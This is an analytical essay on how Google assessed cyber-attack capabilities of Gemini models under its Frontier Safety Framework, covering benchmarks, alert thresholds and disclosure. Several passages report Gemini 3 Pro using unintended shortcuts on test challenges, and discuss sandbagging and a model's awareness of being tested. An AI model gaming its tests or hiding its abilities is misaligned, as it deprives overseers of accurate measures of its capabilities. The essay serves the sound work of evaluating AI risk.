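*Gemini 2.5* compares the easy, medium and hard grades to the abilities of a college student, a graduate student and an experienced cybersecurity professional. Google used 48 challenges for that report, presumably leaving out the two strawman tasks.

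Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 16% of its 1,270 attempts. The paper's totals are not entirely consistent, because its list of successes includes one challenge graded hard, which the model solved 10% of the time.

The model solved 40% of the challenges in operational security and 30% of those in malware development, but only 11% in reconnaissance and 6% in exploiting vulnerabilities. Each skill has so few challenges that one more success would noticeably change its figure. Still, it is surprising that the model did best at operational security, which involves staying hidden. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that these tasks usually didn't require long series of perfectly typed commands. Most existing tests would have missed this strength. In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) note that AI cyber tests often overlook evasion and persistence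 (keeping long-term access to a compromised system).

The model mostly failed in two ways. It got the details of commands wrong, for instance by inventing an option that a tool doesn't have, and it fell back on generic strategies or got stuck trying slight variations of one that wasn't working. Longer tasks gave it more chances to get a command wrong. If a model gets each command right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete ten steps in a row 60% of the time but thirty steps only 21% of the time.

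Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could neither carry out a full attack nor significantly assist with a high-impact one. The results are weaker evidence for the conclusion about assistance, because a competent human operator could often correct the model's failures by fixing a mistyped command or suggesting another approach.

### What an attack costs and how much of it AI could do

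To get from a count of solved challenges to the cost of an attack, Rodriguez and colleagues proposed combining measures such as speed and reliability into a "cost differential score" for each model, with more weight on the most common or most important attacks. Their main results for Gemini 2.0 Flash are solve rates and a heat map of the attack phases where costs might fall, rather than a single score.

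Google described its cost model in the Gemini 3 Pro report. It studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyber attacks of the last 15 years, including ransomware, data theft, state espionage, attacks on critical infrastructure and worms (malware that spreads by itself). It split each attack into the seven phases of the attack chain, from reconnaissance to actions on objectives. One or two experts per attack estimated what each phase had cost, and Google estimated how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. The report does not include the estimates.

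The calculation assumes that AI does its part for free. Let *w* be a phase's share of the total cost and *a* the share of that phase that AI can automate. The cost that remains in each phase is *w* × (1 − *a*). Adding this up over all seven phases gives the fraction of the original cost that remains, and dividing one by that fraction gives the factor by which the total cost falls.

Here is an invented attack that costs $1 million without AI.

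| Phase | Cost without AI | Share AI can automate | Cost that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | $100,000 | 90% | $10,000 |
| Weaponization | $300,000 | 90% | $30,000 |
| Delivery | $50,000 | 80% | $10,000 |
| Exploitation | $150,000 | 80% | $30,000 |
| Installation | $50,000 | 80% | $10,000 |
| Command and control | $100,000 | 70% | $30,000 |
| Actions on objectives | $250,000 | 68% | $80,000 |
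| Total | $1,000,000 | 80% | $200,000 |

If AI can't automate 20% of an attack's cost, the total can fall at most fivefold, however good the model is at everything else. For a tenfold cut, that share has to be 10% or less. Even if AI completely took over weaponization, exploitation and command and control, the attack would still cost $110,000, about a ninth of the original cost. The same limit is known in computing as Amdahl's law, which describes how the part of a program that can't run faster limits the speedup of the whole.

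AI isn't free, which makes a tenfold cost reduction even harder to reach. Suppose people have to do 10% of the work, measured by cost, and AI does the other 90% at a twentieth of the human price. The AI's part then costs 4.5% of the original total and the whole attack costs 14.5%, so the reduction is only about sevenfold.

A benchmark result can affect this calculation by changing how much of a phase the experts think AI can automate. Suppose an older model could automate only 40% of weaponization in the invented attack. That phase would still cost $180,000 and the whole attack $350,000, less than a threefold reduction. If a new model solved most of the tool development challenges, the experts might raise the share to 90%, which would make the reduction fivefold. But the Gemini 3 Pro report contains no rule for how many solved challenges justify such a change.

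The result is also sensitive to small errors near the critical level. An attack becomes 12.5 times cheaper if 8% of its cost remains, but only 8.3 times cheaper, short of tenfold, if 12% remains. When one or two experts review a past attack they know mostly from the outside, their estimates are unlikely to be accurate to within four percentage points. The model is therefore more useful for identifying the phases that matter most than for determining whether a particular system has crossed a threshold.

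Another problem is that averaging across attacks can hide a large drop in the cost of one kind. Google uses its challenges to estimate "the average amount of cost reduction" that a model would offer. If nine kinds of attack become twice as cheap and a tenth becomes thirty times as cheap, the average reduction is 4.8 times, well below the level, but attackers can switch to the tenth kind. They may also find new kinds of attack that avoid the expensive phases, and past cases can't be used to estimate what those would cost. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt and suggest updating the basket as they do.

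### One success is enough

Google gives a model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counts the challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model with a 1% chance per attempt therefore has about a 10% chance of solving the challenge in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 200.

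Google gave newer models more attempts so that it could better measure their performance on difficult tasks they rarely complete. The table applies the same 1% chance to the number of attempts Google reported for each model.

| Model | Attempts per challenge | Chance of a "solved" result at 1% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | 10–30 | 10–26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (hard challenges) | 50 | 39% |
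| Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 | 87% |

The number of attempts can greatly change a model's score. A model with a 1% chance of solving each of the 12 hard challenges on any one attempt would solve about one of them, on average, with ten attempts at each, and about ten of them with 200 attempts at each. Someone who saw only these two scores for the same model would think they came from different models, one far more dangerous than the other.

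Google acknowledges that its scores don't allow a strict comparison between models. It gave Gemini 3 Pro more attempts, more steps per attempt and extra tools, including web search. It argues that measuring the newest models accurately matters more than keeping conditions the same, because older models are further from the critical levels. This is the right approach for deciding whether a new model is dangerous, but it is less helpful for estimating the rate of progress, which Google needs to set its alert thresholds.

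The scores may be less sensitive to the number of attempts than the example suggests. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved six of the twelve hard challenges when it listed 30 to 50 attempts, and later reported the same score when it listed 100. The score would probably have risen with more attempts if the model had been close to solving many of the other six.

Counting a single success makes sense where an attacker loses almost nothing by failing. Someone developing an exploit can test it on their own computer as often as they like, so even a model that succeeds 1% of the time may be cheaper than a professional. A test with only ten attempts would usually miss this capability.

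### Defenders, noise and human help

A failed attempt can end an attack on a real network, because defenders may notice it. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out. The chance of succeeding before getting caught is one in eleven, or about 9%, even with no limit on attempts. In a test that allows 200 attempts with no penalty for failure, a model with the same 1% success rate would solve the challenge 87% of the time.

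An attacker who doesn't care which organization they breach can move on to another when an attempt fails. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, trying once at each of 200 organizations produces two victims on average. A low success rate is therefore more reassuring about an attack on one well-defended target than about mass attacks on weak ones.

The key skills benchmark does include some defenses. The evasion challenges contain monitoring software of the kind that companies use, and some of them hide from the model how the detection works. Gemini 2.0 Flash did much worse on those, searching a file system undetected in only 5% of attempts, compared with 50% when it could see the detection method. A real security team could also investigate unusual activity, change passwords or take a machine offline, so a model that can evade a fixed program may not cope with people who respond to it.

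Real networks are also messier than test environments. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that a company may have hundreds or thousands of connected machines, each set up differently, while a typical capture-the-flag challenge has one machine or a handful. The model is also given a clear goal, a description of the environment and confirmation that a flag exists, whereas a real intruder has to work out what is worth attacking and when to give up.

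Google's external testers tried to include more of these difficulties when they examined an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Gemini 2.5*, they used simulated company networks with realistic vulnerabilities, misleading or incomplete information and active defenses. They looked at whether the model could improve attackers' skills and speed up repetitive work. Google published only their general conclusion, that the model was capable at cybersecurity tasks and much better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so readers can't tell how much the added realism lowered its success rate.

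All of this suggests that the scores overstate what a model could do in a real attack. But Google's benchmark has the model work alone, so the scores may understate what it could do with human partners. Some test suites do include people, such as Meta's CyberSecEval 3, which Rodriguez and colleagues mention. In its "copilot" scenarios, human operators use a model as a tool.

A model's score also depends on how much effort testers put into prompting and scaffolding. Google's software has the model review what it has learned and check its strategy before each action, and lets it retry up to five times if a command is malformed. *Gemini 2.5* calls the version used for those models "simple". Attackers with months to work could build something better, perhaps with several models working together and a full set of professional hacking tools. Less patient attackers would get worse results than Google's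 testers. Google has to guess how much more a skilled group could get out of a model than its own testers did.

### What the experts add

Google addresses these problems by having cybersecurity experts review the test results and determine whether the model has reached the critical capability level, rather than relying on the scores alone. The experts can consider, for instance, whether a model failed because it lacked a skill or because it made a mistake that a person would easily fix.

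Google also checks whether successes are genuine. It found that Gemini 3 Pro had used an unintended shortcut on two of the hard challenges it solved. Experts read the transcripts, concluded that the shortcut had made the tasks only slightly easier, and counted both as solved. Google also samples transcripts for technical faults, with automated checks for 12 kinds of failure, and looks for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly to avoid seeming dangerous. Google reported no examples of sandbagging by Gemini 3 Pro.

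Expert review is better than an automatic rule that treats a challenge count as a measure of harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Google belongs, lists among the field's open questions how test performance translates into risk. But the experts' judgment is hard to check. An outsider can compare two published scores and still not know how much cheaper the experts think an attack has become, or how strongly they disagreed.

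Harder tests can reduce how much the experts have to guess. Google expected the 50 challenges, most of which test a single skill, to become too easy for models. It worked with an outside partner on another set in which a model has to carry a simulated attack through several stages.

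## April to August 2025: Gemini 2.5 reaches the alert threshold

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach Google's cyber alert threshold. Google released an experimental version in late March 2025 and published a short model card without cyber results on 16 April. It revised the card to disclose the alert no later than 9 May. By then the company was already in a public dispute about whether it had broken its promises to report on its models' safety.

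### Three weeks without a report

*Google breaks its promises*, an issue of the AI newsletter Transformer, reported that Google's announcement of Gemini 2.5 Pro did not contain the word "safety". It called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and contrasted it with those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which had published system cards. However, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) pointed out that OpenAI had released its Deep Research model weeks before its system card, and that critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short.

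Nolan and Kahn, who were writing for Fortune on 9 April, listed three sets of public commitments that Google appeared to have breached:

- At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish a report for every major public release of a model more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to cover tests for dangerous capabilities, as far as Google could responsibly disclose them.
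- After the G7 meeting in Hiroshima in October 2023, Google accepted a voluntary code under which developers report their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.
- At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google promised public transparency about its risk assessments, with exceptions for information that would increase risk or was commercially sensitive. It also promised to explain what part governments and other outsiders play in assessing its models.

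Google DeepMind had told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It mentioned "development evaluations" and "assurance evaluations" (tests by staff outside the team that builds the model) but did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. It did not answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American government's AI institute had tested the model. Google had given the British institute access to earlier generations of Gemini.

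Google published the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. Google listed Frontier Safety Framework tests among the work it had done but gave no results, and wrote that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". The card's detailed safety figures covered compliance with ordinary content policies, such as how often the model broke Google's rules compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

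According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), a Google spokesperson said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that the company had reneged on its commitments. Google said it would publish a fuller technical report once the final version of the model was generally available. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the model card "meager" and saw it as a sign of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency".

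Google's reply is defensible on a literal reading of its promises, since none of the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote sets a deadline and Google was still calling the model a preview. But the White House commitment covered public releases, and the public could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro through Google AI Studio, the company's site for developers. Google was also making it widely available to American college students. A safety report is much less useful if it arrives after people have started relying on the model, so I think the critics were right about the main point.

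Bankston suggested that the results might be missing because Google had not finished its tests, or because it had decided to withhold the results until general availability. The cards do not show whether either explanation is right. In April Google listed the framework tests among evaluations "held prior to release". In the May revision it removed that phrase and moved the framework tests out of the list. It also explained that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. Google could therefore have launched Gemini 2.5 based on those results and found out afterwards that the model had reached the alert threshold, but it has not said when it found out.

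### When the alert became public

Google reported in the 9 May version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber uplift but not the critical level itself.

This version was probably not the first to include the alert. In it, Google corrected earlier results in the same section, including a score for AI research tasks, so it must have already published some dangerous-capability results. The first disclosure therefore came between 16 April and 9 May, about three to six weeks after the launch.

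Meanwhile Google had released a new version of the model on 6 May. Kilpatrick (2025) wrote in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that the company was releasing it "a couple of weeks early" so that developers could use its stronger coding abilities sooner. Google repeated some of its cyber tests on this version and concluded that it was also below the critical level. The card does not give the date of those tests, so Google may have run them before or after the release.

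Google published the technical report *Gemini 2.5* on 17 June, with higher cyber scores, and the card for Deep Think on 1 August.

### What the models could solve

Google used the key skills benchmark to test for uplift and the challenges from 2024 to test for autonomy. The table shows how many challenges each model solved at least once. The figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash come from the study by Rodriguez and colleagues.

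| Challenges | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Pro, March version | 2.5 Pro, May version | 2.5 Pro, June report | 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key skills, easy (8) | 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Key skills, medium (28) | 4 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 17 |
| Key skills, hard (12) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4, on a harder set |
| InterCode-CTF, easy (76) | – | 75 | – | 74 | 73 |
| Google's own, medium (13) | – | 10 | – | 11 | 13 |
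| Hack The Box, hard (13) | – | 1 | – | 1 | 3 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 4 of the 40 medium and hard key skills challenges. The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 15, and by June Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 20. Part of the increase from 4 to 15 reflects the difference between a small model and a large one. Gemini 2.0 Pro would be a fairer comparison, but Google left out five challenges when testing it and warned that the results were not directly comparable.

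In June Google described the model's ability on the hard challenges as "surprisingly high". However, the number solved had risen only from four in the spring to six, which could be due to luck. Google labelled the June figures as covering versions "up to" that of 5 June, so they may also combine attempts by more than one version.

The older challenges showed almost none of this progress because they were by then either too easy or too hard. Google would probably have missed the change that set off the alert if it had kept only its 2024 tests, which is good evidence that the key skills benchmark was worth building.

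Better testing can also make models look as if they have improved. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored significantly higher on the older challenges when Google retested it than in the results Google first published. Google thought this was probably due to further training and better scaffolding. The original tests therefore probably understated what people could do with the model if they had better tools, and the scores for Gemini 2.5 may do the same.

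Google reported that Deep Think did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a revised set of hard challenges. Since June, it had made a few of the challenges more realistic, which also made them harder and lowered the older models' scores. Deep Think's four solved challenges therefore can't be compared directly with Gemini 2.5 Pro's earlier count. Google showed the new comparison as a chart of fractions solved and did not give an updated count for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the text.

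### Why an alert but not the level

Google assessed its two cyber levels separately. For uplift, it found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had improved on several phases of real attacks but was "still limited" in its abilities. In May, Google wrote that the model struggled with "most" of the hard challenges. It changed this to "many" in June, when the score had risen to half. Google triggered the alert because it thought revisions "in the next few months" could produce a model at the critical level.

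Google reported no alert for autonomy. In May it cited the model's difficulty with the hardest challenges, and in June it wrote that the model could not "consistently" complete roughly half of the medium and hard ones. Consistency matters because Google counts a challenge as solved after a single success, while an attacker who relies on a model to run a whole operation alone would need it to succeed more reliably.

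The February definition of the autonomy level did not require full automation, so the model could have reached that level even if, as Google argued, poor results on the older challenges rule out full automation. A model could fail nearly all of the Hack The Box challenges and still make attacks on poorly defended organizations much cheaper by doing most of the work and leaving the rest to a person. The key skills results, which were rising quickly, are better evidence about that possibility.

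Google published no numerical threshold for the cyber alert, so it can only be inferred roughly from the test results. Google's tests of Gemini 2.0 had left it confident about the next generation, which suggests that the 2.0 models were below the threshold. The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 11 medium and 4 hard challenges, was above it. The often-quoted score of 6 out of 12 came later, so it can't have triggered the alert. But the threshold may not be a count of solved challenges, since experts also review the attempts.

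Google disclosed slightly more about its alert threshold for AI research, another field the framework covers. It explained in the technical report that the threshold was a specific average score across a set of research tasks, set above human performance because the tasks were unusually easy for AI. It did not publish that score either.

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) accepted that Google DeepMind's cyber results were low enough to suggest that its models were not dangerous. His main objection was that the company did not state its thresholds or "what exactly would change its mind". He wrote this on 9 June, eight days before Google reported that the model had solved half of the hard challenges. The new result strengthened his objection, because if 4 out of 12 and 6 out of 12 are both reassuring, a reader needs to know what score would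 not be.

He made a similar complaint about OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google was not unusually secretive. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) counts Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro among the most detailed of that spring, along with the reports on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. That study looked at chemical and biological tests, but it suggests that by the summer Google's problem was less a lack of documentation than a failure to explain how it drew conclusions from test scores.

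### What Google did about it

In May Google announced that it was "putting in place" a response plan, which included testing models more often and speeding up work on mitigations. Later documents support some of these claims better than others.

The best evidence is for the extra testing. When Google released the May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, it repeated the cyber tests but relied on the March version's results for every other danger, because cyber was the only area in which the model had reached an alert threshold. Google published more cyber results in June and August. But it had never published a normal testing interval, so outsiders can't calculate how much more often it was testing.

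The second, harder set of challenges also helped Google prepare for later models, although its November report on Gemini 3 Pro did not describe them as part of the response plan.

The claim about mitigations is harder to check. In May and June Google wrote that it had accelerated its work on mitigations, and in August it reported that it had "deployed mitigations" for cyber, without naming them. In November it described some of its safeguards, including filters on users' requests and training that discouraged the model from giving concrete help with attacks, while still allowing it to analyze known flaws or answer general questions about offensive security. Google judged that its cyber mitigations substantially reduced the risk, but it didn't publish a measurement of the reduction or specify which safeguards it had added because of the alert.

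Google has not published the response plan. In June it was still "putting in place" the plan it had announced at least five weeks earlier. The framework required a governance body to approve the plan, but none of these documents records that approval, so outsiders can't tell when the plan was finished or whether Google carried it out in full.

Independent testing did not fill the gap. According to *Gemini 2.5*, outside groups had access to the version released on 6 May for several weeks, through the same AI Studio that the public used. They did not test the final version that went into general release. Google paid the groups and let them choose their methods, but its own experts rated the severity of their findings and decided whether any crossed a critical level.

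### Deep Think and the second alert

Google was more cautious with Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before answering. In a May blog post also titled *Gemini 2.5*, it said it was taking extra time for frontier safety evaluations of the new mode. It ran the full set of tests because the model differed so much from earlier versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then released Deep Think on 1 August.

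Deep Think still met the cyber alert threshold and was below both critical levels. It solved all 13 of Google's own medium challenges for the first time, and 3 of the 13 from Hack The Box. Google gave it only ten attempts at each Hack The Box challenge, so the test could easily have missed things the model does rarely. Early results from outside testers suggested cyber abilities similar to those of previous models. Google ran its tests on a preliminary version with a slightly different prompt and setup, but did not think the differences affected its conclusions.

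The second alert was for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Here Google could not at first rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level, and its response was much more detailed than for cyber:

| | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Google's finding | Alert threshold reached; critical level not ruled out | Alert threshold reached; critical level not reached |
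| Safeguards against misuse | Blocking of dangerous answers, limits on use, monitoring, account bans | "Mitigations", not described |
| Attempts to break the safeguards | Yes, including with jailbreaks | Not described |
| Safety case | Reviewed by Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council before launch | None reported |

An automatic monitoring system flagged suspicious use, and people, including weapons specialists, then reviewed the flagged conversations. Google did this after the model had answered, which was slower than monitoring during the answer but allowed more thorough checks.

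The two columns differ because the framework required a safety case only when a model might be at a critical level, and Google had concluded that Deep Think was below the one for cyber. Some of the new safeguards may also have helped against hackers, because a system for reviewing conversations and closing accounts can cover more than one kind of misuse. But Google's argument for them applies only partly to hacking. Google reasoned that developing a weapon takes many exchanges with the model over a long time, which gives monitors many chances to notice. Someone who needs help with a single exploit may need only a short conversation, which may look just like a legitimate security tester's.

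Google reported that its protection of the model's weights already matched RAND's security level 2, which the framework recommended for cyber. This part of the preparation was therefore complete before any Gemini model was known to have reached the critical capability level for cyber.

### Did the warning work?

The alert was mainly about the models that would follow Gemini 2.5 Pro, so publishing it weeks after that model's release was less of a failure than it may seem. The alert system relies on capabilities growing gradually enough that they don't cross the whole safety buffer between two rounds of tests. Gemini 2.0 was apparently below the alert threshold, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was above it but below the critical level, as intended. In November, Google again confirmed that Gemini 2.5 had not reached the critical level.

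Google stated this assumption slightly less firmly in June than in May. In May it wrote that if a model is below the alert threshold, Google "can assume" that the next ones will not reach the critical level before they are tested. In June it wrote only that they were "unlikely" to.

Once Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold, a revision in the next few months might reach the critical level, so Google had to test each substantial revision before releasing it rather than rely on an earlier model's results. It seems to have done this with Deep Think. It is less clear that it did so with the version of 6 May, which it released ahead of schedule and reported on three days later. The model card does not include the date of the cyber tests. If Google ran them before the release, the process worked well and quickly, but if it ran them afterwards, it released the kind of model the alert had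 warned about without knowing whether it had reached the critical level.

The delay of a few weeks in telling the public did little harm. An earlier warning could have given companies and governments more time to strengthen their defenses, but Google did not report that it could not rule out a model having reached the cyber level until October 2026, some 17 months after the May card. Nobody could have known in May 2025 that the gap would be that long, and Google itself thought it might be a few months.

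Those 17 months do not show that the alert came far too early. Google had said only that a model at the level was possible, and a warning system that never gives an early alert will sometimes give one too late. Google also replaced the definition of the uplift level in September 2025, so its later assessments do not show when a model would have reached the original level, which was a tenfold reduction in the cost of an attack.

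Stein-Perlman expected such tests to have little effect on companies' safeguards or release decisions. The early release in May fits his prediction, and there is no public sign that the cyber alert delayed any model. The extra time for Deep Think and its new safeguards are evidence against it, but the documented safeguards were added in response to the weapons finding. For cyber, outsiders can confirm only more testing and, by November, a general description of the safeguards.

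## September to November 2025: one cyber level replaces two, and Gemini 3 Pro is tested

On 22 September 2025, seven weeks after releasing Deep Think, Google published version 3.0 of the framework, which dropped the cyber autonomy level and redefined the uplift level. In November, Google reported that its newest model, Gemini 3 Pro, had passed the alert threshold for the redefined level but had not reached the level itself.

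### From the cost of attacks to expected harm

In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), a model reaches the cyber uplift level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means harm beyond what attackers would cause without generative AI. The February definition instead required the model to cut the overall cost of such attacks tenfold.

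Expected harm is the number of attempted attacks, multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds and by the damage a success would do. Suppose 20 groups a year try to shut down a power grid, each with a 2% chance of success, and a successful attack does $5 billion of damage. The expected harm is $2 billion a year. Then a model makes the attack ten times cheaper. If other groups had held back because they couldn't afford it, there might now be 100 attempts a year, and the expected harm would rise to $10 billion. If they had held back for fear of retaliation, there might still be only 20 attempts, and the model would add almost nothing to the expected harm.

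The model would have reached the level either way under the February definition, but under the September definition it does so only if the lower cost leads to more harm and $8 billion a year counts as severe. The new definition can also cover a model that makes attacks just four times cheaper, if many more groups could then afford them. This is an improvement, since the level is meant to identify models that could lead to severe harm.

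However, the new definition is much harder for outsiders to check. A tenfold reduction in cost was difficult to measure, but an outside expert could at least estimate what an attack costs with and without a model and compare the result to a published figure. Google has not said how much harm, in money or lives, counts as severe. Expected harm also depends on the world outside the model, so a model could drop below the level without changing if, for example, power companies improve their defenses.

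Google still uses its hacking challenges to estimate how much cheaper a model would make attacks. To apply the new definition, it must also estimate how much more harm the cheaper attacks would do, and it has not published a method for this. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google acknowledged that estimates of expected harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats are "highly uncertain" because there is so little data. Cyber attacks are more common, so there is more data on them, but it is still hard to predict how many new attackers lower costs would attract.

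Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. In November, Google added that it now assessed real-world harm more directly, "rather than primarily focusing on model capability in isolation".

### The end of the autonomy level

Google gave no reason for dropping the autonomy level. The announcement by Flynn and colleagues was mostly about manipulation and models that might resist human control, and did not mention cyber attacks. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025) led with the same subjects and did not report the change either.

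One possible reason is that the autonomy level covered attacks on organizations with weak defenses. Each of these attacks usually does limited damage, so Google may have decided they were not severe enough for a framework about severe harm. It may also have thought the level was redundant, because a model that can run an attack by itself also greatly helps whoever launches it.

But the uplift level may not cover everything that the autonomy level did. It applies only to "high impact" attacks, and Google's examples of these under version 2.0 were attacks on well-defended organizations and critical infrastructure. If a model let one criminal extort $20,000 from each of 50,000 small firms, the total would be $1 billion, although no single attack would resemble Google's examples. Version 3.0 doesn't define "high impact", so it is unclear whether Google would count the campaign as a whole.

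Google kept separate levels for accelerating AI research and for fully automating it. It explained in the Gemini 3 Pro report that the two capabilities would probably appear together, but that either could indicate increased risk on its own. The same argument seems to apply to cyber attacks, because a model might be able to run many simple attacks alone long before it could help experts with a difficult one.

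### What follows an alert

Google also left two earlier provisions about response plans out of Version 3.0. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), a plan might involve pausing deployment or development until adequate safeguards were available, and Google's governance councils had to review and approve the plan. Google may still do both. It reported approving the launch of Gemini 3 Pro through its internal decision-making processes, but that decision was about the model, not the response plan.

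In the same version, Google added rivals' public models to the factors that a safety case could take into account.

### What Gemini 3 Pro could and could not solve

By the autumn of 2025 Google had added the second, harder set of challenges to its key skills benchmark.

| | First challenge set | Second challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| What each challenge tests | Usually one difficult step, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw | A complete simulated attack with several stages |
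| Number of challenges | 50, including 12 graded hard | 13 |
| Coverage | Four key skills | All seven types of attack chain proposed by Rodriguez and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro's result | 11 of the 12 hard challenges solved | None solved from start to finish |

In a challenge from the second set, a model might have to study the target, exploit a flaw to get in, map the internal network and then exploit another flaw to reach its goal. It has to use what it learns at each stage in the next one. However, there are only 13 challenges for seven types of attack, or about two of each type.

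Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first set, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Part of the increase may come from the extra tools and longer attempts Google allowed. Without the two challenges it solved through unintended shortcuts, its score would be 9. Google's experts thought the model could probably have solved both in the intended way, but Google did not report retesting it with the shortcuts removed.

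In *Gemini 3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the shortcuts made the result more troubling, because the model had in effect hacked two of the hacking tests. His argument has some merit, since real attackers also need to find routes that a system's designers didn't anticipate.

Google concluded that the model was below the critical level largely from its results on the second set. It called those results preliminary but wrote that they "confirm" the finding. thezvi was unimpressed that Google had answered a high score on the old test with a new test "which we aren't showing you at all". Google had described the kind of attack it tested but published no individual challenges or partial results, and said it hoped to give more details later.

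### How much the zero proves

The two results are compatible. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of completing any single stage of an attack. Given 75 attempts, the number that Google lists for Gemini 3 Pro, it would almost certainly solve a single-stage challenge. Its chance of completing a four-stage challenge in one attempt would be only one in 10,000. Even with 75 attempts at each of 13 such challenges, it would fail all 13 about nine times out of ten.

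A person working with this model could save the progress after each successful stage and retry only the next one, finishing the attack in about 40 tries on average. So a model can score zero on complete attacks and still be very useful to a patient human attacker.

The example probably exaggerates the difference, because a model can often retry a failed step within the same attempt, and attackers can't always retry safely on a real network. But a test of complete attacks without human help still mainly measures autonomy. Google had just dropped the autonomy level, yet it was now using this test as its main evidence that the model was below the uplift level.

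The number of stages Gemini 3 Pro completed in each challenge would have been better evidence, because a model that usually got stuck at the start would be much less worrying than one that usually failed at the last step. Google's experts reviewed the results and may have considered this, but outsiders saw only the score of zero.

The external testers provided some evidence about whether Gemini 3 Pro could help attackers. They chose realistic scenarios in which a model might increase a person's capabilities, and based the tasks loosely on standard lists of attack techniques. They found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at certain tasks, such as well-defined uses of tools and basic reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates), and that it did better on easy tasks than on hard ones. Google's cybersecurity team judged these findings consistent with its own.

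This gives Google's conclusion some support, since saving time on easy tasks should not make a sophisticated attack much cheaper. But Google did not name the testers or publish their scores. The testers also used a similar, earlier version of the model, while Google's own result of 11 out of 12 was for the final version.

A model that deliberately hid its abilities, which is called sandbagging, could also have scored zero. Google found transcripts in which Gemini 3 Pro showed clear awareness that it was in an artificial environment, but the examples it published came from tests in other fields. Google found no cases of sandbagging, though it reported inspecting transcripts for this by hand only in the AI research and misalignment tests. Sandbagging is still an unlikely explanation for the cyber result, because a model trying to look harmless would have had little reason to solve 11 of the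 12 hard challenges in the first set.

### When Google cannot rule out the level

In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google also set out the designation "cannot rule out being at the CCL". Google mitigates "accordingly" when a model gets this designation, which depends on the safety margin Google leaves for uncertainty.

Suppose again that cyber capability had a single score, with the critical level at 100, and that Google's best estimate for a model is 85. If that estimate could be wrong by 20 points, the true score might be as high as 105, so Google can't rule out the critical level. If better evidence reduced the possible error to 10 points, the true score would be at most 95. Google could then rule out the level, which could change the model's designation even though the model stayed the same.

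This rightly puts the burden of proof on Google, which has to show that a model is below the level instead of waiting for proof that it has reached it. But Google also decides how large the margin should be, and a small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the 13 challenges were a random sample of similar ones, a model that solved none of them could still, at 95% confidence, be able to solve up to about a fifth of all such challenges.

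Google had already treated Deep Think this way in August 2025, when it prepared a safety case for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Version 3.0 of the framework does not include the designation, and it requires a safety case for models that have "reached" a level. Deep Think is a useful precedent, but how Google treats an uncertain case depends on what it means by mitigating "accordingly".

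Google did not apply the designation to Gemini 3 Pro's cyber abilities. It concluded that the model had not reached the level and so did not need a safety case. thezvi thought Google was downplaying the issue and that Gemini 3 probably gave attackers substantial uplift, citing the model's score on the hard challenges and Anthropic's recent reports of cyberattacks. But uplift can be substantial without adding severe harm, and thezvi's review found no frontier safety problem with Gemini 3 overall. The disagreement is partly about how much harm counts as "severe", which the new definition does not specify.

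### Did the alert threshold move?

Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the cyber alert threshold in the spring of 2025, when it had solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges, and by June it had solved 6. Deep Think was also above the threshold in August with 4, after Google had made some of the challenges harder. In November, Google reported a rise from 6 to 11 with Gemini 3 Pro and wrote, "This takes Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold," although 6 would have been enough if the threshold was the same as in the spring.

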